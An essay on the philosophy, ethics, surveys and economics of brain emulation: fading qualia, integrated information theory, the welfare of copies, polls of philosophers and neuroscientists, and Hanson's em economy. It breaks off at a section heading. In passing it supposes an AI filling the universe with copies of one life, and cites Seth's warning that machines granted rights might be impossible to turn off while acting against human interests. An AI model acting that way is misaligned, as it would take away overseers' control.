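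*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) makes a similar point. Chalmers wants to persuade someone who is unsure whether Robot is conscious. Robot also claims to see bright red, so this person already suspects that a system with the right organisation can make such claims falsely. She has no clear reason to trust the same claim from Joe, who is halfway to being Robot. Joe's error would also be easy to explain. If one part of the brain reports on experience by checking signals from the visual areas, a chip that sends the usual signal will produce the usual report, whether or not Joe experiences any redness. Similarly, a person with excellent eyesight would call a red tree green if a device in front of the tree turned the red light green.

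This objection means that the argument is not a proof, but Chalmers did not claim it was. A sceptic about Robot must still accept that careful, rational attention to one's own experience can fail completely after a change of material.

Mogensen tries to avoid even that consequence by supposing that experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that what counts as a brain is vague. If someone replaces a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold a speck at a time, at some stage it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Halfway along Chalmers's series, it may likewise be indeterminate whether Joe is conscious, without his having any dimmer experience to misreport. Mogensen also thinks a sharp cut-off is less absurd than it sounds, because a sentence about bright yellow socks, written more and more faintly, describes equally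 bright socks until the writing disappears. His reply works only if the parts of the pattern produce no experience on their own. Otherwise, replacing just the visual neurons would make someone blind without their knowing it.

A further objection is that the operation may be impossible. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI & Consciousness*, sets out Rosa Cao's case that no chip could do exactly what a neuron does. A neuron's behaviour depends on tens of thousands of ion channels, on the chemicals in the blood, on gases such as nitric oxide that pass straight through its membrane, and on slow internal changes that may not affect its spikes until much later. A device that matched all of this might have to be another neuron. Chalmers can reply that his principle applies only to duplicates that do match. But a copy built from a wiring map and simplified neurons might not match, and then his argument would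 not show that it was conscious.

### Integrated information theory

In Chalmers's series, each chip sits where a neuron used to be. In a data centre, each chip would simulate many neurons. If 20,000 chips shared 86 billion neurons, each would store about four million of them as numbers in memory and update them in batches. Chalmers extends the series to cover such cases. One device takes over the work of two neurons, then of more, until a single worker keeps a written record of every neuron's state and updates them all. He thinks the whole system would still have the original experiences.

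Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, implies that it would not. On this theory, consciousness depends on how far a physical system affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Its measure is called Φ (phi). Take two units that copy each other at every step:

A(t+1) = B(t),  B(t+1) = A(t)

Cutting the connection in either direction changes how the pair behaves, so Φ is above zero. If A affects B but B doesn't affect A, blocking the path from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is zero. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a heap of sand also has a Φ of about zero because it has no causal power as a whole.

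Tononi's theory applies this measure to hardware, so feedback between emulated neurons does not count unless the machine's physical parts affect one another in the same way. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analysed pairs of small systems built from on-off units, in which one system was a basic computer that exactly reproduced the other's behaviour. By the theory's measure, the two differed in experience, whatever the computer was simulating. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) states that, on this theory, an exact brain simulation on digital hardware would have a Φ of about zero, because the little integration present would belong to individual logic gates.

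On this view, whether a copy has a mind could depend on its hardware. The same brain model might be conscious if it ran on a machine whose circuits physically feed back to one another as neurons do.

The verdict is less certain than its precision suggests. The theory requires searching every subsystem and every level of description for the highest Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) takes up Chalmers's question of why no subsystem or level in an ordinary computer could have a high Φ. Findlay and colleagues answer it for a small, simple machine, but applying their result to 20,000 linked processors is an extrapolation.

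Testing the theory is a harder problem. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that for any network with feedback, an engineer could design a larger one without feedback that behaves identically. They called this the unfolding argument. According to the theory, only the network with feedback is conscious, but both would answer every question the same way, so no experiment based on reports could show that the theory was right. Researchers would face the same difficulty with an original and a perfect copy on ordinary hardware.

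### Brains, stomachs and weather

Searle thought that brains produce minds through particular biological powers, as stomachs produce digestion. He imagined a man who follows instructions to open and close valves in a network of water pipes, so that the water follows the same pattern as the signals in a Chinese speaker's brain. Correct Chinese answers come out, but Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese, and he would have said the same of an emulation.

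The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the comparison between brains and computers. Engineers can separate a computer's program from the machine that runs it, but in *The illusion of conscious AI*, Seth argues that brains allow no such clean division between "mindware" and "wetware", since even a single neuron is an enormously complex biological system. If a brain is not running a program, there may be no program to copy. Seth suggests that consciousness comes from being alive, and *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* gives his full case against assuming that computation is enough to produce it.

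In October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi wrote in *Nature* that consciousness is extraordinarily unlikely in digital silicon systems, as Science and Culture Today's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?* (2026) reports. They wrote about AI, but a digital copy of a mind would run on the same kind of hardware. Seth connects consciousness with life, while Tononi's theory would allow it in a lifeless machine with enough physical feedback.

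Many people who share this doubt argue that a simulated brain feels nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Kanai and Ma (2026) reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that this depends on what consciousness is. If it consists in some chemical or electrical property of tissue, a simulation lacks it. If it consists in how a system's internal states affect one another, a machine that really has that organisation is conscious, however people describe it, just as a simulated calculation is still a calculation.

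Kanai and Ma set a demanding test for "really has". The states must be real divisions in the machine, so that altering one changes what happens next as altering the brain state would. Labelling certain numbers "voltage" is not enough. A table listing the right response to every possible input also fails, because it lacks the internal steps. A detailed emulation seems a good candidate, since changing the number that represents a neuron's voltage changes what its neighbours do. Kanai and Ma do not claim that any existing computer passes, and their conclusion holds only if consciousness is a matter of organisation.

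The best evidence for the biological views is that every being generally accepted as conscious is alive. Schwitzgebel finds no developed argument for why life should be necessary. He also gives a reason to doubt that consciousness requires anything like human neurons. The universe probably contains other intelligent species, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all shared the fine detail of human brain chemistry, or if only humans had the right chemistry for consciousness. This makes it plausible that a range of materials could support consciousness, but it does not show that silicon is one of them.

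### What a copy's own word is worth

Because a copy would protest as the original would whether or not it felt anything, asking it would not settle the matter. If it stubs a virtual toe and complains, the odds that it is conscious should change by the factor

P(complaint | it feels pain) ÷ P(complaint | it feels nothing)

For an accurate copy, both probabilities are close to 1, so the complaint is almost no evidence either way. Chalmers similarly concedes that there is no point in performing his switch experiment, because everyone knows in advance that the subject will report no change.

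A language model's reports of its feelings are poor evidence for a different reason. It learned from many human descriptions of feelings, so it would produce similar ones whatever went on inside it. Schwitzgebel argues that outward signs of consciousness are weak evidence in a system that people designed or selected to imitate those signs. Erik Hoel's *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious* describes chatbots' statements about their experience as remnants of training text, guesses at what the user wants to hear, or role-play.

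An emulation's complaint about the toe would instead follow from activity in modelled pain circuits, just as the original's would follow from activity in real ones. A comment in an online discussion of Mogensen's paper, *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, argues that the copy's beliefs about its experience have the same structure behind them as the original's. If only the original were conscious, the match between their beliefs would be a surprising coincidence.

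A biological theorist can reply that the original formed those beliefs while conscious and the scan carried them over, just as a photocopy of a handwritten letter still contains the sentence "I am writing this by hand". The match would then need no further explanation.

For anyone who already thinks the copy feels something, its reports can still be good evidence of what it feels. If silencing its pain circuits stops its complaints of pain, for example, those complaints at least depend on the right internal states. The reports would be weaker evidence if developers adjusted the copy's speech to match recordings of the original person, because that speech would then be partly imitation.

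### Sandberg's rule for emulated animals

Researchers will have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone resolves these disputes. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposed a "principle of analogy" for animals. According to the rule, which BioEdge quotes, researchers should assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. They should therefore treat an emulated mouse as they would a living one unless someone shows that it cannot suffer as a mouse can. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg writes that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the emulation's.

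*The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that Britain requires a licence for any project that experiments on living vertebrates. Under Sandberg's rule, a scientist who wanted to give an emulated mouse a painful disease would need the same kind of justification, even if no law required it. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg also proposed virtual painkillers and a good quality of life for emulated animals. Virtual painkillers could in principle work better than real ones, because a researcher can silence chosen neurons without side effects. But the researcher has to choose the right neurons, since silencing the ones that make the mouse flinch might only hide its pain.

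Sandberg's rule makes no allowance for doubt about whether an emulation can suffer. Suppose a scientist puts the chance that an emulated mouse suffers at 10 percent. An experiment on 100 emulated mice then involves as much expected suffering as one on 10 living mice, which is a good reason to switch. Under Sandberg's rule, the switch helps only as far as painkillers can reduce the emulations' suffering. The low estimate also becomes less reassuring as numbers grow, since 1,000 emulated mice would count as much as 100 living ones, and software is easy to copy. Discounting for doubt seems reasonable when the alternative is hurting a living animal, but it is a poor reason to leave out a painkiller that takes almost no effort to give, especially as the person choosing the percentage usually wants to run the experiment.

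Too much caution is also risky. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, published in Noema, Seth warns that people who give machines rights may be unable to turn them off, even when the machines act against human interests. That risk, which is small for a copy of a mouse, is much larger for a copy of a human.

The first human copies will probably be faulty. One might wake confused, with missing memories or constant pain. It might be unable to speak, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that it was not suffering. According to an article on MacSurfer, Sandberg worries about damaged emulations and monotonous surroundings. By analogy with the rule for mice, a faulty copy should get the care due to a person with a serious brain injury. It would depend completely on its operators, a vulnerability that Chomanski (2022) examines in *Sims and Vulnerability*.

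The original can agree to the risk beforehand, but the copy is the one who would suffer. A careful team would therefore agree with the original on which signs of distress should stop a run, and would pause a faulty copy until someone could repair it. Debugging is harder to excuse, because engineers who restarted a distressed copy 1,000 times for two minutes each would cause about 33 hours of distress, even though the copy would never remember more than two minutes of it.

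### Running the same mind twice

If the engineers used the same starting file and inputs each time, and the program contained no randomness, all 1,000 runs would be identical. They might then amount to a single two-minute experience that the computers produced 1,000 times, rather than 33 hours of experience.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences. He reasoned partly that a large enough universe probably already contains every possible human experience. If exact duplicates shared one experience, the identical episode elsewhere would mean that torturing somebody added no suffering to the universe, a conclusion few people would accept.

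Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks a related question about good lives. Doctors can scan the brains of dying 21-year-olds and continue their lives in sealed computers that nobody will ever observe. They can give N different people one good life each, or run Alice's life N times, and running Alice is cheaper because she needs only one scan. If each life has value v, there are at least three ways to count Alice's runs:

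- each run counts fully, for a total of Nv;
- repeats count for less, a view Kent calls replication inferiority;
- repeats add nothing, so the total stays at v, which he calls replication futility.

On the middle view, the total value may never grow very large. For example, if each repeat added half as much as the run before it, a billion runs would be worth less than 2v.

Kent finds no good reason to prefer running the lives at the same time or one after another. But he finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is a lesser achievement than one with a billion different people. He also thinks "one run" is hard to define. If every wire in a computer were split lengthwise into two that carried the same signals, it would be unclear whether the machine was running Alice once or twice.

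Discounting exact repeats creates a further problem. Suppose a single pixel in one Alice's vision briefly flickers. Kent argues that such a small difference should hardly change the value of the lives, so anyone who discounts identical lives must also discount nearly identical ones. It is then unclear how similar two lives can be before one counts for less, a question Kent raises about worker ants and cows. Counting every repeat in full also causes problems. An AI told to create as many good lives as possible might find the one that needed the fewest resources to run and fill the universe with copies of it.

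Kent's intuition is easier to explain by the value of variety and fairness than by doubt about how much the Alices feel. People may want a universe with more interesting contents, or may think it unfair to give one patient N lives and the others none. Neither reason implies that the eleventh Alice enjoys her life any less. Variety also gives no reason to discount repeated pain. An operator who could stop one of two identical runs of a terrible headache would have good reason to do so, even if the other run continued. It seems safer to count every run, at least for suffering.

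A view that counts runs still needs a way to handle Kent's split wires. Bostrom allows fractional amounts, so that a system could contain one and a half times as much of the same experience. He applies this to Chalmers's half-silicon Joe, who would have the same kind of experience as the original, but less of it. Mogensen replies that this leaves open what happens at the end of the series. If the quality never changes, either Robot is conscious or vivid experience disappears at the last step.

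### Pausing, speeding up and restoring

A paused copy feels nothing, so the pause itself cannot hurt. When the copy resumes, no time seems to have passed. Any harm comes from what it missed. An hour's pause might do it no harm, but during a 20-year pause its children would grow up without it. A pause that nobody intends to end takes away the copy's whole future, as death would, even though the file survives.

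A copy's speed would change how much it experiences in an hour. If a copy ran at ten times human speed, one hour in a locked virtual room would feel like ten, so limits on confinement or working time should be measured in the copy's time. A copy running at a tenth of human speed would experience only 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift, but it would also fall behind everyone it knew.

Restoring a copy to an earlier state erases everything it has learned and all the memories it has formed since. The nearest human comparison is a sedative that stops the brain from storing memories of an operation, which people accept for short periods and with consent. Restoring a copy to erase a trauma it wants to forget could be a kindness. Restoring it because it had begun to refuse orders would be much worse, since the operator's aim would be to destroy that refusal. Restoring a copy also does not undo any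 suffering it went through in the erased period, even if nobody remembers it.

### Deleting a copy that has a backup

How much deletion harms a copy depends on what backup remains and whether anyone will run it. If an operator starts the copy on another machine from an exact, current file and then deletes the old program, the copy loses no more than it would in a pause. If the backup is a year old, deletion destroys a year of memories and relationships. If nobody will ever run the backup, it helps the copy little, if at all.

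Physics may not allow a full backup of a biological person. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a human brain, and regards the question as open. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so a full backup would be impossible if something essential about a person depended on such states. By contrast, anyone with access to a digital program can save it, run it again or rewind it.

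In later talks, Aaronson has suggested that this difference matters morally. If someone deletes a program that has a perfect backup, it is unclear what they have killed. A human life may be precious partly because it cannot be copied or rewound.

This argument is persuasive about how much a deletion destroys, but it has little bearing on whether the copy can be wronged. A backup does not make an hour of pain hurt less. The mere possibility of copying does not lower anyone's moral standing either. If doctors learned how to copy people harmlessly, killing someone who had never made a copy would be just as bad as it is today.

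### One working day

Economists have considered short-lived copies as a source of cheap labour. Suppose an operator saves a copy's state at nine in the morning, runs the copy until five, then deletes it and keeps only the morning file. During the day the copy has a headache for an hour, solves a problem at work and makes a friend. If the operator had left it running, it would have had another 30 good years. How much is lost depends on the view one takes and on what happens to the file.

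| View | Lost if the morning file starts again on Wednesday and runs for 30 years | Lost if nobody runs the file again |
|---|---|---|
| The copy feels nothing | Its work and its value to other people, but no experience | The same |
| Only the total amount of experience matters | Almost nothing, since another run has the 30 years | 30 years of good experience |
| What matters is psychological continuity, as Parfit holds | Eight hours of memories, including the friendship | Everything that would have continued the copy's life |
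| Each run becomes a separate person once it differs from the file | This person's next 30 years, although another person gets 30 | This person's next 30 years |
| A restorable mind has not been killed | Whatever was unique to the eight hours | Nothing final until somebody erases the file |

On every view that allows the copy to feel, it experienced all eight hours, including the headache. If Wednesday repeats Tuesday exactly, Bostrom would count 16 hours of experience and two hours of headache. Someone who thinks exact duplicates share one experience would count eight hours of experience and one hour of headache.

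The views disagree more when the routine continues. Over 250 working days, the operator would run the copy for 2,000 hours, always from the same morning. Someone who treats each run as a separate person would count 250 deaths, while someone who cares about psychological continuity would see one person who works for a year but is reset to nine o'clock on the first day before each run. The answer in the last row of the table is the easiest for the operator, but it seems too easy when the file sits unused, because the copy does not benefit from a future that nobody will start.

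Even if the copy agreed to all this at nine, by five it has a friend to meet again and may want to withdraw its agreement. The operator could ask it then whether it still agrees, and could save its state that evening whatever it answered. Storing the copy would take a few petabytes of memory but no processors, so it would cost far less than running it. The operator could still restart the copy if the view that each run is a separate person turned out to be right.

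## Surveys of experts and the public

Surveys can show what people believe about digital copies of minds, and those beliefs affect what voters accept, what funders pay for and what patients ask of their doctors. Surveys cannot establish whether resetting a copy kills anyone, whether a copy feels pain or whether a person survives being scanned. Most philosophers could agree about survival and still be wrong. Respondents are rarely a fair sample, and several surveys on this subject come from researchers who work for organisations that sell brain preservation.

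### Philosophers on teletransporters and uploading

The PhilPapers Survey is an online poll of academic philosophers. In late 2020 its organisers invited 7,685 of them, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. One question was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" 40.1 percent accepted or leaned towards death, and 35.2 percent survival.

Another question, in PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" A little over half of those who answered chose death, about twice as many as chose survival.

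The gap is hard to interpret because the two cases differ in more than one way. A teletransporter builds a new body of flesh and blood, so few people would doubt that the traveller on Mars is conscious. An emulation might not be conscious, and a philosopher who thinks it would feel nothing has to answer "death" whatever she believes about identity. The word "replaced" is also ambiguous. It could mean a scan that destroys the brain or the gradual procedure that Chalmers would gladly accept. In the same survey, 44 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 19 percent a biological one. On a wide psychological view, a person could survive as a single copy, so doubts about consciousness may explain much of the pessimism about uploading.

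The sample for the uploading question is weaker than the number of responses suggests. The organisers put the question to a random sixth of respondents, about 300 people, and made it optional for the rest. About 800 more people usually answered questions of this kind by choice, and philosophers who volunteer for extra questions may not be typical.

*Who Are You?* (Carroll, 2009) reported an earlier teletransporter result that looks like the reverse, with 36.1 percent of 931 philosophers choosing survival and 31.1 percent death. The difference doesn't show that philosophers have changed their minds, because the 2009 poll covered only 99 selected departments and its published figures counted people who skipped a question or didn't know the topic as "other".

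### Neuroscientists on memory and preserved brains

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed two groups of neuroscientists between August and October 2024. One group had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and of the 273 people they reached, 33 replied. The other had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference, and 279 of 3,830 replied. Of the 312 who replied, 230 finished the survey.

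Of the respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than "molecular or subcellular details". This seems to support the idea of copying a person from a wiring map, but other answers suggest that such a map may not be enough. Only 45.6 percent agreed that a static snapshot of a whole brain, molecules included, would in principle be enough to read out even one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, and 32.1 percent disagreed. Many thought that reading out a memory would also require recordings of changing brain activity, or information about what the animal had experienced. A majority thought that the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules would have to be measured, and electron microscopes barely show these.

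Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, and told respondents to assume that it had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal. They asked for three probabilities:

- that the preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories (median 41 percent);
- that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the animal's memory-based behaviour, using a map of its brain and recordings from other members of its species (median 40 percent);
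- that someone could do so with recordings from the same animal as well (median 62 percent).

The difference between the last two matters for people because researchers can record only tiny samples of a living human brain. So the 40 percent estimate is the one that would apply to human copies, if it carries over from animals to people at all.

Answers to the decoding question formed two clusters, one near 10 percent and one near 75, with the median between them, so there may be no typical respondent. Zeleznikow-Johnston's *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying* nonetheless describes the typical respondent as seeing a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its memories and could eventually be uploaded. Respondents also tended to guess that their colleagues' estimates were close to their own, so many of them may not have known how divided their field was. The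 engram researchers gave a lower median estimate for decoding than the conference group, 30 percent against 50, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

Respondents also named the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that somebody would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The table gives the median answers.

| Species | 10 percent confident | 50 percent confident | 90 percent confident |
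|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation is much later than the "few decades" that Schons and the Allen Institute expect. Part of the difference may be that the neuroscientists had to imagine an emulation whose behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's, a far stricter standard than a minimal brain emulation. Their median is also only a rough figure, because they chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. They answered before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, which could speed up the research.

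The survey's main weakness is its low response rate, 12 percent in one group and 7 percent in the other. However, the invitation described the topic only as the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for uploading had no special reason to open the survey.

### Physicians on preserving the dying

The same three researchers surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for doctors (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*). In the main question, a team preserves an elderly patient within minutes of cardiac arrest, and imaging and biopsies show that the brain is intact down to the synapses and the distribution of key molecules. The physicians estimated how likely it was that enough of the information behind memory and personality remained to make revival possible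 "even in the distant future". Their median answer was 25.5 percent. On a simpler question, 27.9 percent found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47.0 percent found it implausible.

This is weak evidence about emulation. The question doesn't mention it, so physicians could have been thinking of a repaired biological brain, and most have no special knowledge of how brains store memories. The paper compares the 25.5 percent with the 22 percent of patients who reach hospital alive after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest elsewhere. It notes that the two kinds of uncertainty differ, but the comparison is still misleading because the 22 percent counts people who lived, while the 25.5 percent is a guess about a procedure from which nobody has ever been revived, assuming that its first half went almost perfectly.

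Press coverage made the result sound more favourable than it was, as in Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons are weirdly optimistic about cryonics for life extension, survey finds*. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston's summary, neurosurgeons were only slightly more optimistic than other doctors, and the median for every specialty was between about 20 and 30 percent. The survey included at most 40 neurosurgeons, too few to support a firm conclusion about them.

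The physicians' views on medical practice are more useful, because doctors help decide what happens to dying patients. Among the physicians, 70.7 percent said doctors should be allowed to prescribe a blood thinner to a dying patient who wants to be preserved, and 11.7 percent said they should not. Song's rat experiments had relied on such a drug. Opinion was more divided on patients who choose assisted dying, with 44.3 percent saying it should be legal to start preservation once the patient is unconscious but before the heart stops, and 28.8 percent disagreeing. Legalizing this would remove one of the main differences between the best results in animals and what a company can offer people.

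The doctors' invitation named preservation in its title, unlike the neuroscientists', so doctors who were already interested may have been more likely to accept. Gizmodo also notes that all three authors work in cryonics. McKenzie works for Sparks Brain Preservation, and Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Bio, which sells cryopreservation. People with a stake in the results therefore chose the questions, though Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published the full questionnaire, so readers can check its wording.

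### People who provide or buy preservation

Selection bias is a much bigger problem in McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. "Biostasis" covers cryonics, chemical preservation and combinations of the two. Between April and June 2025 the team invited 46 people who work in the field or fund it, whom they found through their own networks and among the speakers at a biostasis conference. 22 people replied, so each accounts for about 4.5 percentage points in the results.

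On average, these practitioners gave emulation a 62 percent chance of ever being technically able to revive someone preserved in 2025 or earlier. They gave 53 percent to molecular nanotechnology, which would rebuild a body almost atom by atom, and 23 percent to more conventional cell repair. Fourteen of the 22 thought emulation would arrive first.

McKenzie and colleagues also asked respondents what they thought of emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible. Thirteen of the 22 mostly or fully expected it to be revival with continuity of experience, and three more leaned that way, for a total of 73 percent. Five leaned towards or held the opposite view, and one was unsure. By comparison, only a little over a quarter of philosophers regarded uploading as survival.

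Neither group is neutral, but the practitioners have more at stake. Anyone who sells or has bought aldehyde preservation, which relies on later copying, has a strong reason to hope that a copy would be the same person. The belief could also come first, since people who already think they would survive as a copy are more likely to join the field or pay for its services. The survey can't separate these explanations.

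Cryonics customers also seem divided. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 percent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The survey's writer finds this baffling and wonders whether these respondents would really consider a 1 percent chance of dying today no worse than a 1 percent chance of that future person dying.

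Copies would presumably be as divided about uploading as their originals. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic might be distressed to learn that it was a copy.

None of the questions dealt with who would run the computer. McKenzie and colleagues, citing a 2020 article by Tena Thau, warn that a person's mind might run on an operating system controlled by someone who doesn't have that person's interests at heart. They note that this should trouble people who expect to survive as the emulation more than people who doubt they would. So the 73 percent figure doesn't show that practitioners want to be emulated, let alone on any terms a future operator might offer.

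### Forecasts about digital minds

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), including researchers on digital minds, AI and policy specialists, philosophers and seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, whether a brain emulation or an AI. They asked respondents to consider only systems whose capacity to fare well or badly was at least roughly as great as a typical human's.

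The median respondent put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 percent. The median estimate of the chance that somebody will have created one was 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Respondents judged brain simulations, the survey's term for models of this kind, the most likely type of system to be capable of experience in principle. But they expected the first digital mind to be an AI system built with machine learning, which is consistent with the neuroscientists' much later estimated date for a human emulation.

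Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. The 90 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the view of Seth, Block and Tononi, who consider consciousness in digital silicon systems extraordinarily unlikely. A survey that drew its experts mainly from consciousness science might have produced a different number.

Respondents also expected moderate public support for basic protections against harm within ten years of the first digital mind, and limited support for full civil rights. These forecasts shouldn't be applied directly to copies of people, because respondents had to assume, for these questions, that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The answers don't show whether people would sympathize more with a copy that has a human name, a family and memories of voting than with an AI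 model, or fear it more.

### What makes people approve or condemn uploading

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asks the general public about digital copies in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. US adults say how much moral concern they think they should show for various kinds of AI, including an exact digital copy of a human brain. Concern for an exact copy would not necessarily extend to the faulty copies that would probably come first.

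The most detailed work on attitudes to uploading itself comes from Finland. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 people: an online pilot with 268 Americans, two laboratory studies with 160 and 221 visitors to a public library near Helsinki, and an online study of 303 Finnish students. Participants read a story based on Moravec's neuron-by-neuron scenario. In the story, a scientist takes in tiny machines that copy his brain. When the machines shut down, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

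Laakasuo and colleagues tested whether details of the story mattered by randomly assigning people to different versions. In the first library study, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and the destination had no detectable effect on approval. In the second, it made no difference whether his heart stopped or kept beating, or whether the story described how he felt afterwards. They conclude that people object to the transfer itself rather than to where the mind goes. But only about 40 people read each version in the first study, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

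The findings about disgust and science fiction are correlations. In the student study, each extra point of interest in science fiction on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.21 points more approval. Each extra point of sexual disgust, such as disgust at overhearing strangers having sex, was associated with 0.17 points less approval, and each extra point of concern for moral purity with 0.14 points less. If two people were otherwise alike, the most devoted science-fiction fan would score about 1.3 points higher than someone with no interest in the genre. That is a noticeable difference on a seven-point scale, but the three traits together explained only about 9 percent of the variation among students. In the second library study, a model with several additional measures explained about a third of the variation.

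Disgust at germs and dirt did not predict condemnation, and participants rated the scientist's actions, on average, below 3 out of 7 for how disgusting they were. Condemnation therefore seems linked to a certain kind of moral outlook rather than to revulsion at the procedure. The studies did not vary participants' disgust or their exposure to science fiction, so they can't show that either one changes people's views. People who already like the idea of new technology may read more science fiction.

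Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading, and infer that participants saw it as extending life rather than dying. But they describe higher scores on their suicide scale as meaning greater approval of suicide, which would reverse the finding. The association also disappeared once they took moral outlook into account. In any case, the scientist in the study's story wakes up, so participants were judging an upload that had worked. Their approval is weak evidence of whether they would expect to survive one.

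Later research also links approval of uploading to beliefs and personality. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, people who believed in a soul or an afterlife, and who also felt strongly that their lives mattered, were the least likely to approve of uploading. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* reports that approval was higher among people more willing to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and among those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. Both studies had 1,007 participants, so they may have used the same sample, in which case they would not be independent evidence.

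### Stated interest and actual sign-ups

Attitudes can also be a poor guide to what people will do. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 249 Swiss adults in March and April 2025. The questions were about cryopreservation and did not mention emulation. Of the respondents, 86.7 percent considered cryopreservation a matter of personal choice if providers met high medical standards, while 13.3 percent called it a violation of common decency. Only 16.4 percent wanted it to be illegal, although the largest group, 44.6 percent, had no opinion. Just 15.7 percent thought it had a good chance of working.

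Some of the authors work for Tomorrow Biostasis, which sells the procedure. Before answering, participants read that a well-preserved brain might hold enough information for future scientists to restore memories and consciousness, and this may have made them more favourable. Even so, the results suggest that few Swiss people would vote to ban preservation, and a ban would also stop anyone from being scanned later.

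The surveys are less informative about demand. About 20 percent of the Swiss sample had signed up for cryopreservation or expressed interest in it, and Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues cite similar figures of 20 percent in the United States and 22 percent in Germany. In the United States that would be around 50 million adults, but only about 3,100 Americans have made arrangements to be preserved. Price is probably one reason for the gap, since cryopreservation typically costs between $180,000 and $220,000 and only 3.6 percent of the Swiss respondents knew that.

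## Economic models of pay and growth when workers can be copied

Few people may ever agree to a scan, but employers would not need many. A law firm that could copy one good contract lawyer could have a thousand fully trained copies of her within days. Robin Hanson has been studying how this would affect pay and growth since 1994.

### The scenario in *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls a running emulation an "em" and describes a world in which ems do nearly all the work. The scenario depends on four assumptions:

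- engineers can emulate brains, copy the emulations cheaply and run them at many speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to speed;
- nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, beyond a limited set of tweaks;
- other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrive;
- markets are competitive and governments regulate little.

The last assumption is a starting point for analysis. Hanson (2012) explained in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that economists predict best when supply and demand operate freely, and that they can then ask what a given rule would change.

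On these assumptions, pay falls close to the cost of the hardware, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. They are poor, earning little more than their upkeep, but they need not go hungry or feel pain, because comfort in virtual reality costs little. Many exist only for one task. An em that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per working hour as one that also rests for sixteen. Biological people can't live on wages this low, so they live on what they own.

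Hanson also expects ems to crowd into a few hot, dense cities, with cooling pipes filling about half the volume. Fast ems would need to be close together because the speed of light limits how quickly they can exchange signals. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, so an em running 1,000 times as fast would react in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so allowing for the round trip, two such ems can share a virtual room comfortably only if their hardware is within 15 kilometres. At human speed the limit would be 15,000 kilometres. Copies running on today's chips probably could not reach even ten times human speed, so the first ones could work together from data centres scattered across a continent.

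### Why pay falls to the cost of hardware

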